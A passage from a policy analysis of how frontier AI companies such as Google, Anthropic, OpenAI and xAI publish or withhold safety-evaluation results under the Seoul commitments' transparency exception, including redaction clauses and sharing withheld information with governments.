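The account of safeguards has the same weakness. Google writes that its guardrails "may include" filters on users' requests and further training on safety guidelines, so it is unclear which of these it used for Gemini 3 Pro. It judges that its safeguards against cyberattacks "substantially reduce the risk posed", but does not report how often testers defeated them. There may be good security reasons not to describe a successful attack on a filter, but it is harder to see how an overall success rate would help an attacker.

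Google has published test results for its Gemini models without disclosing the alert threshold it compares them with. It measures progress towards automated AI research with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take a human engineer several hours, on a scale where 1 matches a human-written solution. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. Google reports that both models are below the threshold, but an outsider cannot tell whether another rise of the same size would cross it.

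On the substance, Google can reasonably answer that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of the work in question. The critical level requires an AI that can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. But in the full report, Google relied on the benchmark, reasoning that rapid acceleration of AI research was unlikely "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low". By February 2026 the average score was above the human solution's, so the argument depends on what Google counts as low.

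Without a numerical threshold, readers also cannot see the effect of a change in the framework. Google reported that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro has not reached it under version 3.0 of the framework, although it did notably better than Deep Think on part of a biology benchmark. Google says the new method is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may be true, and Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution, but readers cannot work out whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the alert threshold under the previous version.

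The third weakness to look for is a decision reported without a reason or without anyone responsible for it. Google says it released Gemini 3 Pro because the model reached no critical level, but it attributes the approval only to its internal processes. Version 3.0 of its framework no longer names the councils that take part in decisions. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google could halt a deployment independently of the executive leadership. If a release turned out badly, outsiders would not know whose judgement had failed or whether anyone had objected.

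### Reporting by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Anthropic divides its reporting differently, into two layers, according to Samadi's (2026) *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on how companies document safety. A system card accompanies the release of a model, while a Risk Report, which Anthropic promises every three to six months, covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, each Risk Report must discuss how severe harm could occur, evaluation results, safeguards, the overall risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic meets these requirements, its reports will cover the remaining risk and the reason for accepting it, which are missing or thin in Google's two documents.

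Anthropic's policy also assigns responsibility to named roles, so an outsider would know whom to hold responsible. Internal experts draft the report, and the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy approve it. If the case for accepting a risk rests mainly on Anthropic adding little to the danger from other companies' models, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve.

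The timetable is a weakness, however, because if Anthropic releases a model just after a Risk Report, up to six months may pass before the next regular one. Until then, the public depends mostly on the system card. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic commits to outlining the reasoning behind the release, which is what someone examining a single release decision needs. Anthropic has also admitted that confidently ruling out some capabilities has become harder, and that its assessments can be more subjective than it would like. This admission is useful because readers then know that "below the threshold" may be a judgement rather than a measurement.

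OpenAI's framework requires two kinds of internal report. A capability report assesses whether a model has reached OpenAI's High capability level or the more dangerous Critical level. A safeguards report explains how the planned controls would prevent severe harm and how much risk would remain. According to Samadi, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in the main risk categories and its reasoning for deployment. For models beyond the High threshold, it also promises to disclose the safeguards.

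As Samadi summarises it, the list of what OpenAI will publish does not include the estimate of remaining risk or the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews that estimate. These omissions matter because OpenAI's leadership can accept a risk against the group's advice, and a system card could include everything on the list without disclosing that they had done so. OpenAI could fix this by publishing the group's recommendation, or at least whether the leadership followed it, neither of which would require technical detail.

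These are promises about reporting, and a company can keep a promise to publish a reason without giving an informative one. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, examined eight release documents and related frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He concluded that these documents have become part of how companies answer to the public, even when the evidence that matters most for the decision stays internal.

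The risk assessment domain of the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers the assessments that companies carried out on their current flagship models, not their stated commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because of its broader set of evaluations and its varied work with outside testers. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. The grades are only indirect evidence of good reporting because the domain covers the quality of the tests as well as what companies disclosed about them.

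The institute criticized xAI after finding no data on whether its models can carry out AI research, and no procedure linking a threshold breach to a deployment decision. Because xAI had not specified what a breach would lead to, readers of a model report could not check whether the company had acted as promised, even if the report included every score.

### Late and missing reports

Paragraph VII sets no deadline, so a company that publishes its model report weeks after a release does not break the wording of the commitments. But until the report appears, people use the model without knowing what the company found, and journalists or officials who might have questioned the release lack the information to do so.

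Two 2025 releases besides Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrate the problem. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and dated its model card 20 August, 42 days later.

OpenAI's reason has some basis in the Seoul text, whose duties apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By April 2025 OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models on the market. But no outside body decides what counts as frontier, and deciding it requires the kind of evidence that a model report contains. A company that relies on this reason should publish at least the comparison that supports it. A page of test results showing that a new model is no more dangerous than one the company has already reported on would answer most objections.

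xAI published the Grok 4 model card in the same month as its final framework, which dropped the draft's specific thresholds. A report on launch day would have let readers compare the model with those thresholds while they still applied.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a milder case from 2026. Google published a model card with results in every domain of its framework, but the full account it refers to covers the previous model. A count of releases with model cards would include Gemini 3.1 Pro as a success, just like a release with 25 pages of evidence.

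### What the transparency index measures

The broadest measurement of developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

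The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Among the other signatories of the Seoul commitments, Mistral's score fell by 37 points within a year, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2.

The drop in the average overstates the decline in transparency. The researchers replaced or tightened many of the indicators, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information. They also added four companies, all with low scores on Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025): 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

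Some of the decline is real, though. The developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell to 30%, from 74% a year earlier.

The index is not a reliable measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments. IBM ranks as the most transparent company in the index's history, yet METR does not count its published document as a framework for managing severe risks. Both assessments can be right, because many of the indicators concern training data, labour, computing power and energy, on which the commitments require nothing. A company can therefore score well without disclosing what would make it stop developing a model.

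The findings on evaluations bear more directly on paragraph VII. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often give limited insight into their methods and too little detail for others to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Overlap can make a model look safer than it is, because a model trained on the harmful requests in a safety test may refuse those and still comply with new ones.

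The index has its own limits as evidence about 2026. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the researchers scored o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4, Llama 4 and Grok 3, so the scores do not reflect later reports such as the one on Gemini 3 Pro. This matters for xAI, whose disclosures seem to have changed since. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), said that xAI shared no information about its models' risks or its steps to reduce them. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute criticised gaps in xAI's evaluations, which implies that xAI had published some evaluations by then.

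## Deciding what may be withheld

When a model report lacks a numerical threshold or a reason for the release, the company may have withheld it under the exception in paragraph VII, or may never have considered publishing it. Readers usually cannot tell which, but they can work out what the exception allows companies to withhold and check whether it covers the missing information.

### What the words allow

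In the text AGORA reproduces, signatories must provide public transparency "except insofar as doing so would increase risk". The other ground for withholding is that publication would "divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree that is "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Almost every phrase in these exceptions limits what a company may withhold.

"Insofar as" means "to the extent that", so a company may remove the part of a disclosure that would do the harm, but it still owes the public the rest. If one paragraph of a ten-page account describes how to get past a filter, the exception covers that paragraph. Computer Weekly read the clause more broadly at the time, reporting that companies would not have to provide "any information" if one of the conditions applied. On that reading, a single dangerous detail could excuse a company from publishing a whole report, and "insofar"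 would have no function.

"Doing so" refers to publication, so a company has to consider what would happen if anyone could read the information, not the danger of showing it to a few officials.

Because the clause uses "would" rather than "could", a company needs some reason to expect that publication will increase risk, and merely being able to imagine how it might is not enough. The clause does not specify whose risk counts, but elsewhere in the commitments "risk" refers to the dangers that frontier models pose. Lawsuits and bad headlines are dangers to the company, so they do not count as risk here.

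The hardest phrase to interpret is "sensitive commercial information", which the commitments don't define, although they do define "frontier AI" and "home governments". A narrow definition would cover information that is valuable because competitors lack it, such as an unpublished training method. A broad one would cover anything whose publication could cost the company money. The broad definition cannot be right, because publishing evidence that a model is dangerous nearly always costs its developer money. The exception would then cancel the transparency duty in the cases where the public most needs it.

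Belfield notes that competition policy sometimes treats cost structures and release dates as commercially sensitive. Training data is harder to classify. Companies pay rights-holders for data or build their own datasets, and a good dataset that competitors do not know about gives its owner an advantage, so withholding it for that reason fits the exception. But critics allege that companies also withhold information about training data because it could reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. That reason fits the exception poorly, since the information would be valuable to the people whose work the company used and not to a rival developer.

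A company also cannot "divulge" what outsiders already know. Belfield points out that satellite images can show a computing cluster's energy source, such as gas turbines on site. He expects the location of the largest training runs to become more obvious, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training frontier models.

Finally, a company may withhold information on commercial grounds only if the harm to the company from publishing would be "disproportionate" to the benefit to society. If the two are about equal, the harm is not disproportionate and the company should publish. A company that asks only whether publication would help its own reputation has not applied the test.

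The company itself decides how all of these terms apply. Paragraph VII does not require it to consult anyone, record its reasoning, or disclose that it has withheld something.

### Whether safety risks must also be weighed

It is unclear whether the proportionality condition applies to both grounds for withholding or only to commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk justifies withholding, however small the increase or useful the information. If it applies to both, a company must also weigh the added risk against the benefit of publication.

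The difference between the two readings matters most for information that is slightly dangerous but very useful, such as how often skilled testers defeated a model's safeguards. A high figure might encourage a few more people to try. If any increase in risk justifies withholding, a company that honestly expects this effect may keep the figure secret. If the risk must be weighed against the benefit of disclosure, the company must also consider the customers and officials who would learn that the safeguards are weak. Under either reading, a company may withhold a working recipe for a pathogen.

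The grammar does not settle whether the proportionality test applies to both grounds for withholding or only to commercial information. "Increase risk to a degree" is as natural as "divulge information to a degree", and no comma separates the two grounds. Belfield discusses proportionality when he turns to commercial information, which suggests that he connects it with that ground. But when he considers whether naming a model's outside testers could make them targets for cyberattacks, he says it would probably have "marginal or no impact" on their risk. If any increase in risk justified withholding the names, a marginal one would be enough, so on this item his argument fits the reading that applies the test to both grounds.

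The better reading is that both grounds for withholding information, risk and commercial sensitivity, require a company to weigh the harm of disclosure against its benefit. Without that comparison, the risk ground has almost no limit, because nearly every fact about a powerful model could help someone cause harm. There is a case for treating risk more strictly, since severe harm may be irreversible, companies cannot estimate it well, and a company in doubt should probably withhold a dangerous detail. But a company can account for this by giving severe harm great weight in the comparison. No body has the authority to impose this reading on a signatory that disagrees.

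### Earlier versions of the exception

Three texts from 2023 show how the two grounds developed. The oldest, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), sets out the commitments companies made that July. Companies promised to report only on significant new releases that were more powerful overall than any model then available, so the duty applied to few models. Their reports could leave out tests for dangerous capabilities, but there was no exception for commercial information. The text mentions commercial secrecy only under security, where companies promised to treat a model's unreleased weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) as "core intellectual property".

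The closest forerunner of the Seoul wording is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of possible practices published on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. The government recommended that companies redact two kinds of information from public reports on their models. The first is information that exposes vulnerabilities or helps dangerous capabilities spread, unless publishing it would be "sufficiently helpful" in reducing the risks from the model. The second is commercially sensitive information, such as detailed information on training data, and for this the government set no such condition.

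The UK document is inconsistent. In the sentence on commercial information, the government also told companies to redact whatever exposes a model's capabilities. Taken literally, this would rule out publishing the capability evaluations that it recommended a few lines later. But the government also warned that overly strict criteria could lead to "excessive opacity", and suggested that companies adopt written policies on what to share, with an independent panel of experts from several disciplines to oversee them.

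The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which AGORA dates to 30 October 2023, has the shortest clause. Its third action calls for public reports with "meaningful information" on every significant new release, including details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The fourth action concerns sharing information with governments, other companies and researchers, and ends with the sentence "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights." Because this sentence appears under the fourth action, it is doubtful whether it limits the public reports. Intellectual property is also a narrower category than sensitive commercial information, which may include, for instance, a release date.

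The Seoul commitments improved on the UK document's commercial-sensitivity exception by requiring companies to weigh commercial sensitivity against the benefit to society. But they left out the independent panel and the written policies, which would have given outsiders some way to check how companies weighed the two.

The UK document also bears on the ambiguity about risk, because its only balancing condition applied to dangerous information. The UK government announced the Seoul commitments seven months later, so the drafters probably knew the document, though the resemblance does not prove that they worked from it. If they did, they are more likely to have extended the condition to commercial information than to have dropped it for dangerous information.

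### A test in four steps

A company first has to establish that paragraph VII covers the item. A company that leaves out the salaries of its safety staff, for example, does not need the exception, because they have little to do with how it carries out paragraphs I to VI. If the duty does cover the item, the wording of the exception supports four questions, in this order:

1. Would publication increase risk, and for whom? The company should be able to describe who could do something harmful with the information that they could not do without it.
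2. What would a competitor gain? Know-how that saves a rival months of work counts for a lot, while knowledge that a company's safeguards failed a test counts for little.
3. What would the public lose if the company withheld the item? The loss is greatest when outsiders need the information to check a promise and cannot get it elsewhere.
4. Would a summary, a delay or a redaction avoid the harm? If so, "insofar as" obliges the company to publish in that form.

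Asking the questions in this order prevents a company from taking the common shortcut of stopping once it finds one good reason for secrecy. Even a company with a strong reason has to answer the last question, because a reason to withhold a detail seldom justifies hiding that the detail exists. The following table applies the questions to five items that might appear in a model report.

| Item | Risk from publication | Gain to a competitor | Loss to the public if withheld | What the company should do |
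|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol for a bioweapons test | High, because questions and prompting methods could guide an attacker | Moderate, because good tests are expensive to design | Outsiders cannot repeat the test | Withhold the protocol, but publish the purpose, type of task, graders and outcome |
| Pass or fail against a threshold | Low | Almost none | Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework required action | Publish |
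| Training compute (the number of calculations used to train the model) | Low | Clues to cost and performance, mostly before release | Outsiders lose a check on the expected capabilities | Publish at release, as a range if necessary |
| Name of an outside evaluator | Very low | Almost none | Outsiders cannot judge the evaluator's skill or independence | Publish, unless there is a specific threat |
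| Reason for the release | Very low in general terms | Some insight into strategy | Outsiders cannot check the decision against the framework | Publish, with specific passages redacted if necessary |

The bioweapons protocol is the clearest case for withholding. In 2023, the UK government wrote that summary results of tests for dangerous capabilities may be suitable for the public, while detailed techniques for bringing out those capabilities may be harmful to publish. Delaying publication would not help much, since a method for growing a pathogen is as dangerous a year later. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because they can end up in later models' training data.

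Publishing a pass or fail result carries some risk. The UK government warned that news of a dangerous capability could motivate others to acquire it. If a company announces that its model can help build a weapon, someone may try harder to steal the model or break its safeguards. But once the model is on public sale, determined attackers can explore it themselves, so secrecy mainly keeps the result from people who don't intend to misuse it. The argument for secrecy is stronger for an unreleased model, where a short delay in publishing might be reasonable.

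Training compute is harder to judge. Belfield acknowledges that disclosing it could give competitors insight into performance and costs, since compute is a large part of what a model costs to train. But he points out that frontier regulation often uses compute thresholds to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and that outsiders can use the figure to help estimate energy use and emissions. Compute can also be used to check other disclosures. Scaling laws describe observed regularities in how performance improves with more computation and data, so the length of a training run, its compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capability level should be consistent. Belfield suggests checking these against one another and asking further questions if they don't match. If a company withholds one of the four, the check on the other three is weaker.

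Whether a company may withhold compute and training dates depends partly on timing. Before a run, a competitor could use the dates to bring forward its own launch, but after release they are of little use to it. A company could therefore justify withholding these facts in advance but have no reason to leave them out of the report that accompanies the model. Belfield would go further, because he sees large benefits in advance notice, for example in giving schools and retraining providers time to prepare. Whether those benefits outweigh the harm depends on how precise the notice has to be. A school can plan around a quarter of the year, which is less useful to a competitor than an exact date.

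Companies should almost never withhold an evaluator's name. Belfield thinks they are unlikely to regard it as commercially sensitive, since they already name their evaluators in papers and system cards after training. Withholding names would also do little for evaluators' security, because so few public institutes and specialist firms do this work that attackers could guess most of the names. An evaluator that has received a specific threat would be an exception, and a company could then describe the evaluator's qualifications without naming it.

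Companies are most tempted to withhold their reason for a release. The true reason might be that tests showed a wide margin of safety, or that a competitor was about to launch. Only the second kind of reason is commercially sensitive, and it is also the kind the public most needs to know, because paragraph IV makes the remaining risk the test for going ahead. A company could redact the competitor's name or the expected sales and still disclose that competition influenced the decision.

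The test also applies to the alert thresholds that Google left out when it published its models' scores on RE-Bench. An attacker could not learn how to do anything from the thresholds, and a competitor would learn only how cautious Google is. If Google relied on the exception, it would have a weak case, but paragraph VII does not require it to disclose whether it did.

### An invented report with 20 results

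An invented example shows the effect of silent withholding. A company runs 20 tests on a new model, and each test has an alert level at which the company must act. Seventeen of the results contain nothing hazardous. Of the other three, one contains laboratory steps for handling a pathogen, one a working cyberattack, and one a method of getting past the company's own filters. The model reaches the alert level in two of these three tests and stays below it in all the others.

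If the company publishes nothing and cites the three hazardous results as its reason, it fails the test, because publishing the other 17 (85%) would harm no one. If it publishes the 17 and never mentions the others, readers would get the false impression from accurate figures that the model stayed below the alert level every time. It did so in 18 of the 20 results, and in only one of the three from the most dangerous areas.

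A note that the company withheld three results on safety grounds would prevent that impression, and journalists or officials could ask about them. But the note alone is not enough, because the outcomes are not hazardous. The hazard lies in the laboratory steps, the attack and the method, which the exception allows the company to remove. The company should publish the subject and outcome of all 20 tests, including the two in which the model reached the alert level.

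Suppose also that five of the 17 harmless results show the model performing worse than a competitor's on safety. The exception should not cover these five. Publishing them could reduce the company's sales, and the company would certainly call them commercially sensitive, but the competitor would not learn how to build anything and customers would learn which product is safer. If the company withheld these five and the three hazardous results, it could publish 12 favourable results and describe them accurately, and no reader could tell that eight were missing.

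### Redaction clauses in company frameworks

Companies have written their own versions of the exception. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows disclosures about results and safeguards to be "redacted or summarized where necessary", for example to protect intellectual property or safety. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate document on its legal obligations and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

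OpenAI's clause contains both Seoul grounds but differs from paragraph VII in three ways. First, the words "such as" leave room for further grounds. Second, "necessary" refers to protecting the company's property or safety, and OpenAI does not promise to weigh either against the benefit to the public. A redaction can be necessary to protect a trade secret of trivial value and still deprive the public of something important, although a strict reader could regard "necessary" as the tougher standard because it rules out redactions that are merely convenient. Third, OpenAI does not promise in this clause to mark what it removes. Summaries are especially hard to detect because readers see a complete text.

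The redaction clause may not let OpenAI withhold its reasoning for a deployment. OpenAI promises to publish that reasoning, but the clause mentions only "results and safeguards". OpenAI could answer that it uses "results" loosely, since the framework introduces everything OpenAI promises to publish about a release, including the reasoning, as information about its results.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a more detailed clause. Anthropic aims "to minimize redactions" in its Risk Reports and gives four reasons for making them: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is not exhaustive, and the intellectual property reason also covers "other confidential business information". The policy's text therefore gives Anthropic more grounds for secrecy than the Seoul commitments allow. Its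 legal obligations include contracts with third parties, so the company could agree to keep something confidential and later cite that agreement as its reason for a redaction. Under paragraph VII, such a contract would not be enough unless publication also increased risk or did disproportionate commercial harm.

The policy's introduction gives two examples of details that Anthropic may redact: its training methods and the "organizations with whom we work". Training methods are a strong example of commercial sensitivity, but the names of partner organisations are a weaker one if they include the evaluators whose work the company relies on.

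Anthropic goes beyond the Seoul commitments on redactions. It promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly, although it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". This lets readers see where the gaps are, and the silent omission in the invented example would breach the policy.

Outside reviewers may also check the redactions. In a review, they receive the report with only the redactions that legal prohibitions or Anthropic's legal rights require, then publish an opinion on whether the public redactions strike "a reasonable balance" between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. This is close to the weighing in paragraph VII, except that someone outside the company does it. Reviewers also consider whether the redacted material is relevant to any substantive disagreement they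 have with the report.

Anthropic must get such a review in only two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, although that review may be private. The second is when the report covers a model that can automate AI research to the degree set out in the policy and the redactions are significant, meaning that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. A report on a less capable model could therefore have equally significant redactions without any outside review. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether redactions are significant, but the company promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled readers.

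An older example of withholding on the risk ground is Anthropic's October 2024 description of its planned security measures, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said it had kept the description general to protect "sensitive security details". But it disclosed that it planned to require approval from several people for access to model weights and to set up decoys, including fake weights, to catch intruders. An attacker who reads this learns that decoys exist but not which files they are. The exception should work this way: Anthropic gave a reason, published a summary and withheld only the details that would help someone break in.

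### The case for the exception

Security is the best argument for letting companies withhold information. A duty to publish everything would force them to release attack methods along with the evidence that their models can carry out attacks, which few critics of secrecy would want. But this argument supports only the risk ground and does not justify withholding a cost figure or an unfavourable comparison. When companies cite safety and competition together, it is difficult to tell which concern explains the decision.

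The argument for withholding information on commercial grounds is that full disclosure would discourage testing. A thorough test of a dangerous capability can take months of expert work, and a company would have less reason to develop the next one if competitors could use its published methods without paying. It might also avoid tests that could produce embarrassing results. The exception addresses the reasonable concern about methods by allowing a company to publish results while keeping valuable techniques secret. Possible embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, since signatories have already promised in paragraph I to assess risks, and a company that tests less because others may see the outcome is failing to keep that promise.

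Supporters can also argue that staff may write more frankly about a model's weaknesses if they know that competitors and journalists will not read every sentence. An internal document that records doubts is better than a public one from which lawyers have removed them. Redaction can preserve some of this frankness, because the company can keep a full internal version and publish most of it. But the public benefits only if the published version still includes the main doubts. If the company withholds all disagreement, the published report will mislead outsiders, however candid the internal version is.

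A more practical defence is that companies might not have signed without the commercial ground. The White House commitments are some evidence against this, because leading companies accepted a reporting duty with no such exception. That evidence is limited because the Seoul commitments cover thresholds and internal decisions that the earlier ones did not, and competition between developers may have made companies more cautious by 2024.

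Two other reasons for secrecy are weaker. Companies may object to the work of disclosing information, but Belfield replies that they already have it and that documenting it costs a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. They may also fear that sharing sensitive information would breach competition law. Belfield argues that this problem arises when a company shares it privately with a few competitors, and should not arise when the company publishes it or gives it to a government.

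### The case against it

The main objection is that the company judges its own case. It gets all the commercial benefit of secrecy, while other people bear the harm from missing information. Even an honest company will tend to notice what a competitor could gain from a disclosure more readily than what a stranger could learn from it. A company can show the material in confidence to an outsider who has no stake in the result, which answers the usual reply that nobody else can weigh the information because only the company knows what it contains. The UK government proposed something similar in 2023 with its independent panel, and Anthropic's outside reviewers would do this for some reports. The Seoul commitments do not require either.

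The other serious objection is that outsiders cannot see when a company uses the exception. A missing test result may mean that the company did not run the test, ran it and withheld the result, or forgot to include it. Only withholding involves the exception, but readers cannot tell which of the three happened. They therefore cannot challenge the company's reasoning or distinguish careful use of the exception from abuse.

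Marking each omission would solve most of this problem while revealing very little. An attacker or a competitor would learn almost nothing from a line stating that the company removed one result on cyberattacks for safety reasons. In rare cases, the existence of a test may itself be sensitive, for example if officials asked for it because of a secret threat. The company could then mark the omission without naming the subject. Some later laws limit redaction more strictly than the Seoul commitments do, but signatories can mark omissions without being legally required to.

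Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to learn from one another. Belfield gives the example of a developer that promises to run an uplift study, a controlled trial of how much a model helps its users. Such studies take longer and cost more than automated tests, but competitors that see the promise can match or improve on it. If every company treated its testing plans as a trade secret, none would face pressure to match the others.

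On balance, the objections do not justify removing the commercial-sensitivity exception, because a training method can be worth a great deal to a competitor while revealing little to the public about whether a model is safe. But the objections do show that the exception should require notice of each omission and an outside opinion on the most important ones, neither of which would expose a trade secret.

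### How often companies have used it

The one documented case of a later signatory citing competition as a reason for secrecy predates the Seoul commitments, so it was not a use of their commercial-sensitivity exception. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* records that AI laboratories used to publish compute requirements and design details with large new models, but that OpenAI declined to do so for GPT-4, released in March 2023, "due to competition and safety concerns". This claim of commercial sensitivity was open but vague, because OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding two kinds of information and a reader cannot tell which reason applied to which.

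Under the Seoul wording, OpenAI would have had to consider design details and total compute separately. Design details could save a competitor much work, so they fit the commercial-sensitivity exception well. Total compute would reveal less, and the earlier practice of publishing it suggests that companies could once tolerate disclosing it, though competition has grown since. A rough figure might have been enough for outsiders to estimate the model's capabilities.

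How often signatories have used the exception since May 2024 is unknown. Even a complete search of their published documents would miss any company that withheld information without saying so. A low total could mean that companies rarely use the exception or that they rarely disclose it.

Outsiders can still test a suspicious omission by comparing companies. If several developers publish the number of attempts behind a test score and another does not, it is hard to believe that the number is a valuable secret. The comparison is less useful when the whole industry withholds the same item, since the companies may share a good reason, or each may just not want to disclose first.

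## Giving governments what is not published

Companies that withhold information under the exception "should still share more detailed information which cannot be shared publicly" with trusted actors, "as appropriate", according to the second sentence of paragraph VII in the text AGORA reproduces. These actors include a company's home government or an "appointed body".

The exception is much easier to defend if companies give governments what they do not publish. Publishing the laboratory steps from a pathogen test is dangerous, but a biosecurity official can use them to judge whether the company interpreted its results correctly. If nobody outside the company sees them, the public has only the company's word that it was right to keep them secret.

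### Who should receive the information

Eleven of the 20 signatories have their headquarters in the United States, so most of what signatories withhold from the public should go to the US government, if it goes to any government.

An "appointed body" most naturally means one that the home government has given this job. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement of 5 May 2026, describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, joint research and best practice. That role does not expressly include receiving a company's reasons for a release, but it is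 close to the kind of appointment the Seoul wording implies.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a weaker position than CAISI because the UK is not the home government of any signatory. An American company would satisfy paragraph VII if it shared everything with CAISI and nothing with AISI. If it shared only with AISI, it would have to argue that sharing with its own government was not appropriate.

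A home government may also limit what foreign institutes can receive. In June 2026 the US government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, effectively taking them off the market (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Fortune). It then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available again. Such controls could prevent a company from giving AISI a model, or technical details about it, without American permission, and the commitments' phrase "as appropriate" would easily cover that situation.

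### What to share, and when

The word "cannot" ties this duty to the exception, because it refers to material that a company has good grounds to keep from the public. If the company simply preferred to leave something out, it must still publish that information, even if it has already shown it to an official. "More detailed" also implies that the public has already received something less detailed, which fits the view that a company must publish a summary where it can.

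Paragraph VII lets companies withhold information from the public on grounds of commercial sensitivity, but its second sentence does not repeat this exception. A company can therefore keep a training method from its competitors, though it has no stated reason to keep it from its own government. It could cite "as appropriate" instead, but if those words restored the whole exception, the second sentence would have almost no function, because a company could withhold the same material from everyone on the same ground.

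The phrase "as appropriate" is broader in paragraph VII than in paragraph II. Paragraph II says thresholds need input from trusted actors, "including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", where the qualification most naturally applies only to the governments. In paragraph VII, a comma separates the phrase from the list of recipients, so it can also qualify the act of sharing. A company might sensibly use this latitude to send a pathogen protocol to cleared specialists instead of a general ministry, or to wait until the recipient can store it securely, but neither concern justifies sending nothing.

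Paragraph VII does not say when companies should share unpublished evidence with governments, but its purpose suggests they should do so before release, because officials who see the evidence later can respond only once the model is in use. The same problem arose in testing in 2025, when AISI got late access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Access to a model is not information about a decision

Officials who test a model can find out what it does without learning why the company decided to release it.

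| What officials want to know | If they test the model | If they receive the company's unpublished information |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | They find out for themselves, within the time and tools they have | They get the company's results and have to trust them |
| How well do the safeguards work? | They can try to defeat them | They get the company's success rates and known weaknesses |
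| How close is the model to the company's threshold? | They cannot tell unless the company discloses the threshold | They can tell, if the company includes the threshold and its margin |
| Did anyone inside the company object? | No evidence | The internal advice, if the company includes it |
| Why did the company go ahead? | No evidence | The company's reasons |

Paragraph VII calls for information rather than access to models. A company could give CAISI every model months before release and still fall short of the paragraph if it never handed over the test results and reasoning it had withheld from the public. Access matters under paragraph I, which says companies should consider evaluations by their home governments. Information and access also complement each other. Officials cannot detect a badly designed test from the company's account alone, but without that account they may not repeat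 the one test that worried the company's own staff.

The British government's description of its partnership with Google DeepMind distinguishes access to models from the exchange of information. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords on 2 February, Lloyd (2026) said the company would give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". Separately, it would exchange technical information on the capabilities of frontier AI, their effects in the world, signs of accelerating progress, and new security risks. Both are useful to AISI, but neither includes an account of a particular release decision, and "priority" access may not mean access before release.

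CAISI's agreements also provide more access to models than information about companies' decisions. According to NIST, the center evaluates models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to fulfil it, so testers who saw only refusals would underestimate what a skilled user, or someone who stole the model, could extract. The agreements also "support information-sharing", but NIST's statement does not describe what companies share. The stated aim is for the government to understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition, which does not include checking whether a company kept to its own safety framework.

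### What the British government discloses

Since February 2025, the UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It publishes the memoranda on its website, but the record of what happens under them is much less public.

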